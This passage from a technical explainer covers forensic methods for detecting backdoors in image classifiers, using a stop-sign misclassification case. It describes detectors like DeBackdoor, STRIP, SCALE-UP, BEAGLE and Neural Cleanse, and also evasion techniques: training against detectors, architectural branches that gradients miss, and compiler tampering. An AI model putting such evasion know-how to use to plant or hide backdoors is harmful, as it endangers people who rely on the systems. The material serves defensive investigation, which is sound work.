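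With these estimates, AEVA computes a small change that moves the image into the class under test. For most classes this change spreads across the image. For a backdoor's target class it tends to concentrate on the few pixels where the trigger belongs, so AEVA looks for an unusually high peak. A single image is not enough, because in a trial on small photographs, 47% of the peaks for a backdoored class fell within the range of the clean classes. If investigators take the highest peak from six images, the chance of missing the class drops to 0.47⁶, or about 1%, if the images behave independently. AEVA uses 40 images per class, adds up the highest peaks from all source classes and flags any class with an anomaly index above 4.

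Guo and colleagues tested AEVA on three collections of photographs, with 240 backdoored and 240 clean models for each. It correctly identified 91.7% to 96.7% of the backdoored models and 95.4% to 99.2% of the clean ones. It was less accurate when the attacker used several triggers for the same class. With three triggers its accuracy was 48.3%, but summing the five highest values instead of using only the peak raised it to 88.3%.

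AEVA also failed on patches larger than about 14 by 14 pixels in 64-by-64 images. Guo and colleagues consider such patches too conspicuous to be practical. Their view is not very reassuring for road signs, because a patch of this size covers less than 5% of the image and many real signs carry larger stickers.

### DeBackdoor's templates and its score

B3D and AEVA both look for one class that stands out. This fails if the attacker has targeted every class, and a search for small patches is poorly suited to finding a trigger that is a colour filter or a warp. DeBackdoor (Popovic et al., 2025) instead searches for a trigger with a high attack success rate and judges each class separately. It needs confidence scores and a few dozen clean images.

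The investigators first choose a template, which defines the kind of trigger and the values that the search may vary:

- For a patch, the search varies the position, size and pattern.
- A blended overlay covers the whole image, and the search varies its pattern and its strength at each pixel.
- A warp starts from a grid of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 points, each with a horizontal and a vertical shift, which the software stretches smoothly over the image. The search therefore has only 18 to 72 numbers to find.
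- Faint noise uses the overlay template with a much tighter limit on strength. It approximates attacks such as LIRA, which trains a second network to produce barely visible noise for each image.

Popovic and colleagues tested the tool on colour filters as well.

The attack success rate is a poor guide for the search. On 32 images it can take only 33 values, and most small improvements leave it unchanged. Suppose a new patch raises the classifier's confidence in the target class on a stop sign from 5% to 20% and lowers its confidence in "stop" from 70% to 60%. The new patch is better, but the label is still "stop", so the success rate doesn't change.

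DeBackdoor therefore uses a continuous attack success rate. For each triggered image it takes the gap between the target's score and the highest score of any other class, and then computes

continuous attack success rate = average over the images of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−λ × gap))

The number λ sets how sharply the result changes around a gap of zero. A very large λ reproduces the ordinary success rate, while λ = 0 gives 0.5 for every trigger. Popovic and colleagues got the best results with λ = 0.6 and report a correlation of 0.9998 between the continuous and ordinary rates.

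As printed, the formula cannot produce the reported results with λ = 0.6. The paper defines the gap in terms of confidence scores, so the gap cannot exceed 1 and the result cannot exceed about 0.65. Yet the reported results go up to 0.999, and the cut-off is 0.95. The software most likely uses the gap between logits, which has no upper limit. Investigators can calculate this gap from exact confidence scores, because it equals the logarithm of their ratio. In the stop-sign example, it rises from ln(5 ÷ 70), or −2.6, to ln(20 ÷ 60), or −1.1, and the image's contribution rises from 0.17 to 0.34. Anyone who plans to rely on the 0.95 cut-off should first check the code that Popovic and colleagues released.

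### Simulated annealing step by step

A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck. It may settle on a weak patch in one corner when a much stronger one exists elsewhere, because every small move away from the weak patch makes the score worse. Simulated annealing avoids this by sometimes accepting a worse candidate, often at the start and hardly ever at the end. DeBackdoor runs it separately for each target class:

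1. Start with a random trigger from the template.
2. Make a small random change, such as altering one pixel of the patch, moving the patch or changing its shape.
3. Stamp the new trigger on 32 clean images, send them to the classifier and compute the continuous attack success rate.
4. Keep the new trigger if its rate is higher than the current one's. If it is lower, keep it anyway with a probability that depends on the temperature, a number that falls as the search proceeds.
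5. Repeat from step 2, for 10,000 steps in all.

The temperature at step *k* of *s* is ε × (1 ÷ (*k* + ε) − 1 ÷ (*s* + ε)), where ε controls how fast it falls. In standard simulated annealing, the probability of keeping a worse candidate is exp(−drop in score ÷ temperature). If ε were 100, for example, the probability of keeping a candidate that lowers the rate by 0.02 would be 98% at step 1, 78% at step 1,000, 13% at step 5,000 and practically zero near the end.

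DeBackdoor reports a backdoor if the best trigger for any class has a success rate above 95%. Popovic and colleagues chose this threshold because most published attacks reach it. The search makes thousands of choices using the same 32 images, so the final trigger may work better on them than on other images. Investigators should test it again on several hundred fresh images, which requires few additional queries compared with the search. They should also collect both sets of images themselves, since a dishonest supplier could choose samples on which the trigger works badly.

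### How well DeBackdoor finds each kind of trigger

The first large test used models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest in 2022. The organisers had fine-tuned clean networks to add backdoors triggered by patches or overlays, while penalising differences that might reveal the backdoors. DeBackdoor achieved a ROC-AUC of 1.0 for both kinds of trigger on traffic signs and on two collections of small photographs. For handwritten digits it reached 1.0 with overlays but only 0.9 with patches, because some patches were large enough to change the digit's shape. It outperformed B3D, AEVA and all 39 contest entries, including the winner, which was trained on the weights of 1,000 example models.

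Popovic and colleagues then tried LIRA and WaNet, an attack that uses a warp as its trigger. DeBackdoor again had a ROC-AUC of 1.0 in every test. On WaNet, AEVA did little better than guessing, and B3D beat guessing only on the digits. Both did better on LIRA, whose backdoored models also respond to some fixed patterns the attacker didn't plan. DeBackdoor's perfect results on WaNet are something of a best case, because it searched the same four grid sizes the attackers had used.

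A further test covered backdoors that work on signs of all classes and backdoors confined to one source class. For traffic signs, the shares of backdoored models detected and clean models wrongly flagged were as follows:

| Trigger and source | DeBackdoor | FreeEagle | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, all classes | 100% / 0% | 99% / 3% | 100% / 0% |
| Overlay, all classes | 98% / 0% | 99% / 4% | 100% / 0% |
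| Colour filter, all classes | 96% / 4% | 100% / 3% | 51% / 5% |
| Patch, one class | 100% / 2% | 89% / 3% | 21% / 5% |
| Overlay, one class | 76% / 0% | 76% / 4% | 33% / 5% |
| Colour filter, one class | 74% / 4% | 84% / 5% | 4% / 5% |

DeBackdoor does well given that, unlike FreeEagle and Neural Cleanse, it doesn't need the model's weights. FreeEagle is still better at finding colour-filter triggers. The comparison is approximate because most of the figures for the other methods come from the FreeEagle paper.

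DeBackdoor also detected every backdoor in a test where the trigger was an everyday feature. The attackers had trained photo classifiers to mislabel rams standing in a green meadow. None of DeBackdoor's templates describes a meadow, and Popovic and colleagues do not say which template detected the backdoors. Presumably the training had created some simpler trigger by accident, as it had with LIRA.

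The recovered triggers often look nothing like the originals. For traffic signs, the patches that DeBackdoor found had a texture similarity of 0.034 to the attacker's patches, on a scale where 1 means identical. Random patches scored 0.013. Dong and colleagues found that a trigger often worked in many positions besides the original one. If a search of the company's classifier produced a green smudge, the stickers in the logs could still be the attacker's trigger, so investigators would have to test the stickers themselves.

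Clean models can respond to triggers too. When Popovic and colleagues searched clean traffic-sign models for patches, the best candidates favoured one class, which other signs could apparently imitate easily. The risk of a false alarm grows with the permitted patch size. In the digit experiments, large patches had a success rate close to 100% on clean models. Investigators therefore need to fix a size limit before they start, because the 95% rule is of little use without one.

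### The number of queries for 43 classes

With DeBackdoor's settings, searching one template for one target class takes 32 × 10,000, or 320,000 queries. Searching that template for all 43 classes takes 13.8 million. The published algorithm scores the current trigger again at every step, which would double these counts, but storing the earlier score avoids this. The warp and noise searches need only 1,000 steps each.

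The times in this table assume that the service accepts ten images per second:

| Search | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, 43 target classes | 13.8 million | 16 days |
| Patch, overlay, four warp grids and noise, 43 target classes | 34.4 million | 40 days |
| Patch, all 1,806 pairs of source and target class | 578 million | 22 months |
| Patch, from "stop" to the eight speed limits | 2.6 million | 3 days |

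The last search is the natural place to start, because every incident in the logs involves a stop sign that the classifier labeled as a speed limit sign.

A rate limit restricts the search far more than computing power does. On one graphics processor, DeBackdoor needed about a minute per class for a traffic-sign model, so it could search all 43 classes in about 43 minutes and all 1,806 pairs in about 30 hours. If the classifier runs in the vehicles, the company can remove a computer from one and query it on a workbench, though it may be slower than that processor. A remote service may charge for each query, and its operator would almost certainly notice millions of nearly identical stop signs.

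The older methods do not need fewer queries. B3D tests 100 variations per step, so with batches of 32 images it would reach DeBackdoor's 13.8 million queries after 100 steps for each of the 43 classes. Dong and colleagues specify neither their batch size nor the number of steps, so the total is unclear. AEVA needs several rounds, and a single gradient estimate for each image takes 14.4 million queries (43 target classes × 42 source classes × 40 images × 200 queries). Guo and colleagues found that images from eight classes were sufficient in most cases on a dataset with 200 classes. Using eight source classes here would reduce a round to about 2.8 million queries.

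Rounding can make scores almost as uninformative as labels. If the classifier is 97% confident in "stop", the other 42 classes share 3%, or about 0.07% each. A candidate trigger that raises one of them to 0.4% makes it nearly six times as likely, but a service that rounds to two decimal places shows 0.00 before and after. With hard labels, DeBackdoor would have only the ordinary success rate, which can take 33 values. Popovic and colleagues tested something close to this by increasing λ, and detection became significantly worse.

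*REStore* (Le Roux, Kallas and Furon, 2024) appeared the year before DeBackdoor. It treats a working trigger as a rare event and searches for one using rare-event simulation, without estimating gradients.

### The smallest possible number of queries

Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, asked how few queries could in principle be enough to find a trigger. Their problem is much simpler than a real investigation. The investigator knows the target class, has a complete list of candidate triggers, and knows that the suspect is one of *H* fully described models, all backdoored, but not which one. Each query returns a hard label, and computing time is unlimited. The investigator must name any trigger whose success rate reaches a chosen threshold.

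Hwang and Seok constructed two families of models, FAST and SLOW. Exactly one candidate trigger works on each model, and it also works on the corresponding model in the other family. Any given query produces each label as often in FAST as in SLOW. The families differ only in which models return which wrong label. In FAST, the wrong labels can halve the number of remaining possibilities with each query, while in SLOW an unlucky answer may eliminate only one model.

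The minimum number of queries that guarantees success is log₂(2*H* ÷ 3) for FAST and *H* ÷ 3 − 1 for SLOW. If the investigator learns only whether the answer was the target class, both families require *H* − 1:

| Possible models | FAST | SLOW | Target class or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 1,572,864 | 20 | 524,287 | 1,572,863 |

The team trained residual networks to behave exactly this way for the three smaller sizes, and all 6,048 responses matched the design. Tolerating some risk of failure lowers the figure in the last column only slightly. With 48 models and a 10% risk, it drops from 47 to 43.

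An investigator therefore cannot calculate how many queries are needed from a backdoor's success rate, even with a table of how often each label occurs. The results also suggest recording the exact wrong label for every query, because a log of only whether the target appeared may discard most of the useful information. The bounds are of little use as forecasts for the sign classifier, since nobody has a list of the models it might be. They also don't apply to detection, because neither family contains a clean model.

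Hwang and Seok derive another bound, closer to practice, for an investigator who tries random candidates. Suppose that 1 candidate in 10,000 works, that every candidate's success rate is at least 10 percentage points from the threshold, and that the investigator accepts a 5% risk of failure. Then 36,889 candidates, each tested on 745 images, are sufficient. That is 27.5 million queries for one known target class, about 86 times as many as DeBackdoor uses. But under these assumptions, random sampling comes with a guarantee that DeBackdoor's 10,000 steps of simulated annealing lack. Simulated annealing is proven to find the best solution only if it runs for enough steps, and nobody knows how many steps are enough for a given classifier.

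### Backdoors that the search can miss

Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which recognises only the kinds of threat in its database. A new kind of trigger may go undetected until someone writes a template for it. The comparison is a little too pessimistic, because the patch template also caught some attacks it wasn't designed for. But an attacker can train the model to avoid such accidental detection. Hwang and Seok point to BELT, an attack that trains the model not to respond to patterns that only resemble the trigger, which would remove many of the partial successes that guide a search.

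A mixed batch of images can hide a backdoor that works on only one source class, just as an overall attack success rate can. If the backdoor affects only stop signs, a random batch of 32 signs from 43 equally common classes contains, on average, fewer than one stop sign, so the search would probably move towards something other than the trigger. DeBackdoor can avoid this by using images from one source class at a time, which requires the 1,806 searches in the table. Even then, it missed about a quarter of the single-source traffic-sign backdoors that used an overlay or a filter.

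The 95% cut-off misses weak backdoors. On traffic signs attacked with LIRA, DeBackdoor's average score was 93.4% when all images had the same target and 59.3% when each source class had its own. Both are below the cut-off, although clean models averaged only 10.2%. Popovic and colleagues recommend a lower cut-off for triggers that a template only approximates. The right cut-off depends on the template, since clean traffic-sign models averaged 46.9% with the warp search. Without clean models for comparison, an investigator can't tell whether a score of 60% is suspicious.

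The search also cannot detect triggerless poisoning, such as feature collision, or an inherited backdoor that causes only general errors after fine-tuning, because no single target class would reach a high score in either case.

### Interpreting a failed search

A failed search should lower suspicion only as far as the method's detection rate justifies. Suppose investigators initially put the chance of a backdoor at 10%, and the only kind they consider is one triggered by a colour filter on stop signs. DeBackdoor detected 74% of such backdoors and wrongly flagged 4% of clean models. After a negative result, the chance would fall to (0.10 × 0.26) ÷ (0.10 × 0.26 + 0.90 × 0.96), or about 3%.

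A negative result is weaker evidence if the trigger might lie outside the templates. If the investigators split the initial 10% chance of a backdoor equally between stop-sign filters and triggers that DeBackdoor flags no more often than it flags clean models, a negative result lowers the total only to 6.6%. The triggers DeBackdoor cannot recognise account for 5.2 points of that. Repeating the search would hardly change those 5.2 points, however many queries the company paid for.

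These detection rates come from laboratory models and unrestricted queries. Investigators can test how well they hold under a real service's rounding and rate limits by poisoning a similar model and running the same search on it under the same restrictions. If the search misses the planted backdoor, its failure to find one in the suspect model is only weak evidence that the model is clean. The investigators' report should also state exactly what the search covered, such as patches of up to 6 by 6 pixels that make the model classify at least 95% of stop signs as one speed limit, with 10,000 steps per class.

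## Testing images that may have exploited the model

The delivery company already has images that may contain the trigger, so it need not start from random candidates, as a search through queries alone does. Testing one of the misread stop signs with the methods below takes between six and about 1,500 queries, while even the narrowest DeBackdoor search takes 2.6 million. The tests all rely on the idea that a trigger effective on many images must outweigh whatever else they show, so the model should still give the attacker's label after large changes to the rest of the picture. An ordinary mistake usually depends on the details of one image and should disappear when those details change.

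### Blending the image with others

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, overlay the suspicious image with clean images, one at a time, and send each blend to the classifier. The test needs confidence scores and a small collection of clean images. For each blend, the investigator computes

entropy = −sum over all classes of (confidence × log₂ confidence)

and then averages the result over all blends. Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its confidence in one class. With 43 classes it can reach log₂ 43, or about 5.4 bits, when the model spreads its confidence evenly. A low average suggests a trigger.

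Suppose there are three classes and two blends. For a stop sign with a sticker, the confidence scores are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 in one blend and 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in the other. The entropies are 0.16 and 0.33, which average 0.25. For a clean stop sign, the scores are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 in one blend and 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in the other, and the average entropy is 1.52.

Gao and colleagues present this score as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula measures how uncertain the model is about each blend separately. The score would still be low if the model confidently classified one blend as "stop" and the next as "yield". Investigators should therefore also record the predicted labels and check that they stay the same across blends.

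STRIP sets its cut-off using only clean images. On German traffic signs, clean images averaged 0.53 bits, and a cut-off of 0.081 gave a 1% false-alarm rate. At that cut-off, STRIP missed none of 2,000 triggered images, and ten blends per image were enough. It did worst on handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger, missing 1.85% at the same false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rates were measured on clean images in general, but the company would be testing images that the classifier got wrong. Images misclassified for ordinary reasons may score differently, so investigators should also test misread signs that have no sticker.

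STRIP has trouble with triggers that work only on some classes, because a stop sign blended with other signs no longer looks much like a stop sign. Gao and colleagues concluded that an investigator would need known triggered images to set a useful cut-off for such backdoors. The company could try blending its suspicious images only with other stop signs. An ordinary error should then tend to return to "stop", while a trigger should hold the speed-limit label. (Entropy would say little in this case, since two blended stop signs are easy to classify anyway.)

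An attacker who expects STRIP can add blends of triggered images to the training data and label them randomly. When Gao and colleagues tried this, triggered and clean images had similar entropies, and the attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time. But the entropy of clean images rose from its normal value of about 1.1 bits to above 3, which would look suspicious.

### Multiplying the pixel values

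Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, two of whom also developed AEVA, need only hard labels. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, they multiply every value in the image by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, reduce anything above 1 to 1, and send the five copies to the classifier. The score is

scaled prediction consistency = copies that keep the original label ÷ copies sent

An image's score is the share of its brightened copies that keep its label, so a stop sign misread as "speed limit 50" scores 0.8 if four of its five copies keep that label. On backdoored models, clean images tended to lose their label as they became brighter, while triggered images kept theirs. The basic version of the test needs no clean images. Another version uses some from each class (100 in the experiments) to allow for classes whose images keep their label unusually often.

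The paper's mathematical argument covers only a simplified model in which poisoned examples become as numerous as clean ones. The experiments are more reassuring, because the ROC-AUC for triggered images that fooled the classifier was still above 0.95 when only 0.4% of the training images were poisoned.

*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) points out a weakness in multiplying pixel values. A yellow sticker with red, green and blue values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4 turns pure white at the first step, so the test can erase the trigger it is meant to detect. Black and white areas hardly change, which helps some clean images keep their labels. In tests with eight attacks on small photographs, SCALE-UP wrongly flagged 19% to 29% of clean images from ordinary classes and 54% to 94% of those from the target class. Speed-limit signs may be especially prone to false flags because they have black digits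 on white. Brightening might also push any stop sign towards a speed-limit class, so investigators should run the same test on ordinary stop signs first.

The score is also coarse, since five copies allow only six values. *IDEA* (2026) adapted SCALE-UP to software agents that operate a computer through its screen. With a target of 1% false alarms, the cut-off was the highest possible score, so the test never raised an alarm. STRIP caught 93.7% of patch triggers in the same setting but at most 16.9% of any other kind.

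The ROC-AUCs below are all for small photographs. The 2023 figures come from Guo and colleagues, who used the version of SCALE-UP that uses clean images, and the 2024 figures come from Hou and colleagues.

| Trigger | STRIP, 2023 | STRIP, 2024 | SCALE-UP, 2023 | SCALE-UP, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.989 | 0.931 | 0.971 | 0.962 |
| Patch whose position and look vary | 0.971 | 0.884 | 0.970 | 0.969 |
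| Warp | 0.475 | 0.469 | 0.925 | 0.672 |
| Faint pattern unique to each image | 0.498 | 0.364 | 0.945 | 0.942 |
| Overlay | not tested | 0.453 | not tested | 0.644 |

STRIP is no better than guessing on warps, probably because blending destroys them. Its result on overlays is harder to explain, because Gao and colleagues had reported no errors with a cartoon cat laid over the whole image. Perhaps the overlay in the later test was fainter. SCALE-UP's result on warps fell from 0.925 to 0.672 when another team ran the test, so the original figure is weak evidence for clearing an image.

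Guo and colleagues also attacked their own method by training a backdoored model to label brightened triggered images correctly, which lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.467. But that backdoor stopped working when they added a little random noise to the images, so investigators should also test noisy copies of each image.

If investigators have the weights, they can use Hou and colleagues' alternative, which changes the model instead of the image. It multiplies the parameters of several normalisation layers (layers that rescale the signals inside the network) by 1.5. The model then becomes less confident in the original labels of clean images, while its confidence in those of triggered images mostly holds. The ROC-AUC was at least 0.97 for every trigger in the table, but the test still flagged 69% of clean target-class images on models with a warp backdoor.

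### Swapping regions with 30 clean images

Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, avoid blending by moving whole regions between images. Their method needs only hard labels and 30 clean images. It cuts a rectangle from the centre of the suspicious image and pastes it at the same place in each clean image. It then does the reverse, pasting the centre of each clean image into the suspicious one. From the answers it computes five shares:

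- Robustness is the share of clean images that take on the suspicious image's label after receiving its centre.
- Weakness is the share of clean images that keep their own label.
- Sensitivity is the share of trials in which the suspicious image keeps its label after receiving a clean centre.
- Inverse sensitivity is the share of trials in which it takes on the clean image's label.
- Noise invariance is the share of trials in which the suspicious image keeps its label after the addition of random noise.

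If the centre of a misread stop sign contains the trigger and, when pasted onto the 30 clean signs, causes 27 of them to be classified as "speed limit 50", its robustness is 0.9. A large rectangle could have the same effect without a trigger because it contains most of the stop sign. The method therefore repeats the measurements with 16 rectangle sizes and 16 noise levels and compares the results with those for the clean images. Five outlier detectors, one for each kind of share, measure how unusual the suspicious image is, and another combines their outputs.

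Each image takes 1,440 queries (16 × 90). Preparing the detectors with the 30 clean images takes another 43,200 queries, or 72 minutes at ten queries per second. Fu and colleagues used 100 more clean images to choose the cut-off, so the error rates below depend on 130 clean images.

| Trigger on traffic signs | ROC-AUC | Triggered images detected | Clean images flagged | STRIP's ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
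| White square | 0.969 | 98.1% | 3.0% | 0.932 |
| Pattern in varying positions | 0.988 | 99.8% | 1.0% | 0.845 |
| Colour filter | 0.930 | 90.2% | 4.9% | 0.402 |
| Warp | 0.992 | 97.7% | 1.2% | 0.424 |

The method's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.924 to 0.992 across 15 triggers and five datasets. It did worst on a warp applied to small photographs, where it detected 87.1% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 11.2% of clean ones. Warps are difficult because no rectangle contains the whole trigger, so detection depends almost entirely on the noise test. Fu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could try to make a trigger of this kind that tolerates noise about as well as ordinary features do, though the researchers had not managed to build one.

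The method was tested under the assumption that backdoors were the only attack, so the results don't show how it handles images from an evasion attack. It also raises false alarms on clean models. On an untampered digit classifier, rejecting the flagged images reduced accuracy from 98.95% to 95.86%. Thirty clean images would also leave at least 13 of the 43 classes without an example. A flag on one of the company's stop signs would justify a closer look at the sticker but would not establish that the model has a backdoor.

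### Transplanting the sticker onto fresh signs

If the image has a visible sticker, investigators can use the sticker itself in place of the standard rectangles. Gao and colleagues describe a similar earlier detector, SentiNet, which finds the region that most influences the label, pastes it onto other images and counts how many the model then misclassifies. They report error rates of about 6% for both missed triggers and false alarms, and say that it works poorly on large triggers. A large patch can cause errors just by hiding the sign underneath, so investigators also need to test control patterns of the same size.

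For the traffic-sign classifier, the experiment could run as follows:

1. Cut the sticker out of an incident photograph and fill the gap with the red of the sign. If the label returns to "stop", the sticker mattered in that photograph. Paste the sticker back and check that the error returns. If it doesn't, the cutting has probably damaged the pattern.
2. Collect 200 stop signs without stickers that the classifier reads correctly, with one picture per physical sign. Paste the sticker onto each at its original position and size relative to the sign. Work in the full camera frame, so that the usual cropping, resizing and compression come afterwards.
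3. Paste four controls with the same outline onto the same 200 signs: a patch in the sticker's average colour, the sticker with its pixels shuffled, an unrelated sticker and a piece of a real speed-limit sign.
4. Move the sticker and the shuffled version to 24 other positions, then return them to the original position and try eight settings of size and opacity.
5. Repeat the basic comparison on other classes of sign, in case the pattern works only on stop signs.

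Steps 2 to 4 take 13,800 queries, or about 23 minutes at ten images per second. The plain patch shows how much harm covering the lettering does, and the shuffled sticker shows whether the sticker's colours are enough to change the label. The piece of a speed-limit sign shows how easily ordinary features of the suspected target class can change it.

Because every pattern goes onto the same signs, investigators can compare the results sign by sign. Suppose the sticker changes the classifier's output to "speed limit 50" on 164 of the 200 signs, and the shuffled version does so on 6, including 4 that also change with the sticker. Then 160 signs change only with the sticker and 2 only with the shuffled version, a difference far too large for chance. If those last two counts were 14 and 5 instead, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time, and the investigators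 would need to test more signs.

The labels matter as well as the number of errors. A backdoor usually sends the signs to one class, while a patch that merely hides the lettering should produce errors spread over several. The likely results for each explanation are:

| Explanation | Sticker on fresh stop signs | After moving or fading it | Controls of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a visible patch | Most go to one class | Often still works, more weakly when faint | Little effect |
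| One-off adversarial image | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Sticker hides the lettering | Errors in several classes | Depends on what it covers | Similar effect |
| Natural trigger or universal adversarial patch | Most go to one class | Often still works | Little effect |

The changed pixels in a one-off adversarial image usually lose their effect when transplanted to another image, because they work together with the pixels around them. Shifting them even slightly on the original sign often removes the effect. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) notes that an attacker with a backdoor already knows the trigger and needs no new calculation for each image.

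As another check, the company could print a copy of the sticker, fix it to a stop sign on private ground and photograph it from several distances. Gao and colleagues point out that cameras can fail to capture the tiny pixel changes typical of adversarial images, whereas attackers design backdoor triggers to work despite changes in angle, distance and lighting.

If a suspected trigger still works when copied onto other images, the original is unlikely to be a one-off adversarial image, but a natural trigger or a universal adversarial patch would also work this way. The result is therefore stronger evidence of poisoning if the trigger doesn't work on clean reference models.

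A failed transplant is also ambiguous. If the attacker's pattern differs for every image, moving it to another sign may have no effect, as with an adversarial image. Feature collision leaves no pattern to transplant, and an investigator can't cut out a colour filter or a warp.

### Separating captured images into content and trigger

BEAGLE can recover triggers that investigators cannot cut out. It tries to split each captured attack image into the original picture and the trigger. It needs the model's weights, about ten captured attack images and 100 clean ones, the true and false labels, and a GAN, a network that generates realistic images of the relevant kind.

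BEAGLE represents a trigger in one of two ways. For patches and overlays it uses the same mask and pattern as B3D, so the original picture is

original image = (captured image − mask × pattern) ÷ (1 − mask)

If a captured pixel is 0.62, the mask is 0.3 and the pattern is 0.9, the original pixel was (0.62 − 0.27) ÷ 0.7, or 0.5. An opaque sticker has a mask of 1, so the formula would divide by zero. None of the original pixel remains to be recovered, and the GAN has to fill in that area. For filters and warps, BEAGLE treats each pixel of the captured image as a weighted sum of the corresponding original pixel and its eight neighbours, plus a constant.

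The mask and pattern are unknown at first, so BEAGLE starts with a rough guess and repeats these steps:

1. Remove the guessed trigger from the captured image.
2. Use the GAN to turn the result into a realistic picture.
3. Compare that picture with the captured image to improve the guess.
4. Check that the picture and trigger together reproduce the captured image, that the model classifies the picture correctly, and that the trigger sends the clean images to the attacker's class.

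The recovered triggers had an average attack success rate of 96%, compared with 45% for those from an earlier method, Februus.

BEAGLE then describes each trigger by features such as its position, size and colours, or by the weights of its transformation, and groups similar triggers. Cheng and colleagues tested this on five models for each of seven attacks. BEAGLE formed 11 groups, three for each of the two attacks that used three different trigger images and one for each of the other five.

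Each group is used to build a scanner for other models. The scanner searches for a trigger using gradients, as *Neural Cleanse* does, but penalizes candidates that differ too much from the group. One set of polygon patches averaged 1,317 pixels in size, and the penalty applied to candidates smaller than 1,033 pixels or larger than 1,600.

The full evaluation covered 2,532 models, including 2,112 from the IARPA programme. Most of the IARPA image models classified traffic signs. For each test on the IARPA models, BEAGLE learned from only 20 tampered models. On one set with polygon triggers, it raised the accuracy of *Neural Cleanse* from 85.7% to 94.3%. False alarms fell from 85 to 21 among 552 clean models, but missed backdoors rose from 7 to 16 out of 92. Across all trigger types, BEAGLE raised the accuracy of ABS, a scanner that looks for neurons controlled by a backdoor, from about 72%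 to 88%.

Cheng and colleagues also tested four more complex attacks on German traffic signs, with 30 clean and 30 tampered models for each attack. ABS was 50% to 90% accurate alone and 93% to 100% accurate with BEAGLE, which had learned from five other models with the same attack.

The gains depend on having seen that kind of attack before. On 20 clean models and 20 with a warp backdoor, a scanner built from warps was 93% accurate, while scanners built from patches and filters were 50% and 53% accurate, about the same as guessing. If the company's stickers turned out to be triggers, BEAGLE could help to check the supplier's other classifiers for similar patches, but a clean result would be almost no evidence that they were free of warp or filter backdoors.

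BEAGLE also assumes that the captured images are attacks. If the stop signs in the logs were ordinary errors, its search might still find a natural trigger that makes the model label clean stop signs "speed limit". In the scanning tests on small photographs, the warp triggers it found on clean models worked on 80% of images on average, not far below the 88% cut-off for calling a model tampered. Before treating a recovered pattern as the attacker's, investigators should run the same separation on a clean reference model, using stop signs that model misclassifies.

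## Inspecting the model file and reconstructing a trigger

Suppose the company obtains the sign classifier's model file from the supplier or from a vehicle's memory. The training images are still unknown, but investigators can now run the model as often as they like and compute exact gradients instead of estimating them through queries. They can also read the network's structure, and should do so first, because gradients may not reveal a backdoor built into that structure.

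### Looking for unexplained branches

A model file usually holds the weights and a computation graph, which lists every operation between the pixels and the logits and shows where each result goes next. The supplier calls this network a residual network, so investigators compare its graph, operation by operation, with that of the published design of the same depth. Some differences are harmless. The last layer has 43 outputs instead of the usual 1,000, and export software often merges a normalisation layer into the convolution before it. The supplier needs to explain any other difference.

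The most suspicious difference is a path from the image to the last layers that bypasses most of the network. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) introduced backdoors that hide in the architecture, and it lists a link between the input and the output among the main principles for constructing them. Residual networks also have bypasses, but each normally skips just one block.

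A malicious branch can be very simple. Suppose it multiplies together the brightness values of 16 pixels in one corner, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds 30 times the product to the logit for "speed limit 50". A white square in that corner adds 30, enough to override any other class. If all 16 pixels have a brightness of 0.5, the branch adds less than 0.001. Turning one of them fully white only doubles that amount, so a gradient-based search would get almost no guidance toward the trigger.

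The branch contains no trained weights, so retraining the network doesn't remove it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean photographs. The architectural backdoor still had an attack success rate of 96.2%, while the rate for an ordinary backdoor from poisoned data fell below 2%.

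Investigators can overlook such a branch even when inspecting the graph. In a user study that Childress and colleagues cite, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted branch. An attacker can also spread the logic over several layers so that no single operation looks odd, or tamper with the compiler, which turns the graph into machine code. One compiler attack, ImpNet, leaves nothing suspicious in the model's source code. Investigators therefore need to examine both the supplier's file and the program that runs in the vehicles.

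Investigators can test whether the extra operations cause the misreadings even if nobody understands what those operations do. They build the published design, load the supplier's weights into it, and run both the rebuilt model and the supplier's on ordinary signs and on the stop signs from the logs. Small numerical differences are normal. If the two models agree on ordinary signs but only the supplier's reads the stickered stop signs as speed limits, the cause lies in the extra structure or the software around it. If both misread the stickered signs, the extra structure is probably not the cause.

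Automated scanners can check many files at once, but their alarms need the same follow-up. Childress and colleagues report that Protect AI's Guardian scanner examined 4.47 million model versions on the sharing site Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 alarms of all kinds, across 51,700 models. Some were for branches that resembled architectural backdoors, but no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger one of them.

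### How Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger

If the structure matches the published design, any backdoor is more likely to be in the weights. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang et al., 2019) looks for one by trigger inversion. For each class, it uses gradients to find the smallest patch that makes the model assign images from all other classes to that class.

As in B3D, the patch consists of a mask and a pattern, and each pixel's new value is (1 − mask) × old value + mask × pattern. Each pixel's mask value is either 0 or 1 in B3D, but it can be anything from 0 to 1 in *Neural Cleanse*. With a mask of 0.25 and a pattern value of 1.0, for example, a red value of 0.6 becomes 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1.0, or 0.70. Because the mask is continuous, the software can compute how a slightly stronger or weaker mask would change the model's output. For a 32 by 32 colour image, the mask has 1,024 values, one per pixel,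 and the pattern has 3,072, one for each colour channel of each pixel.

The search minimises

total loss = average classification loss for the target class + λ × sum of the mask values

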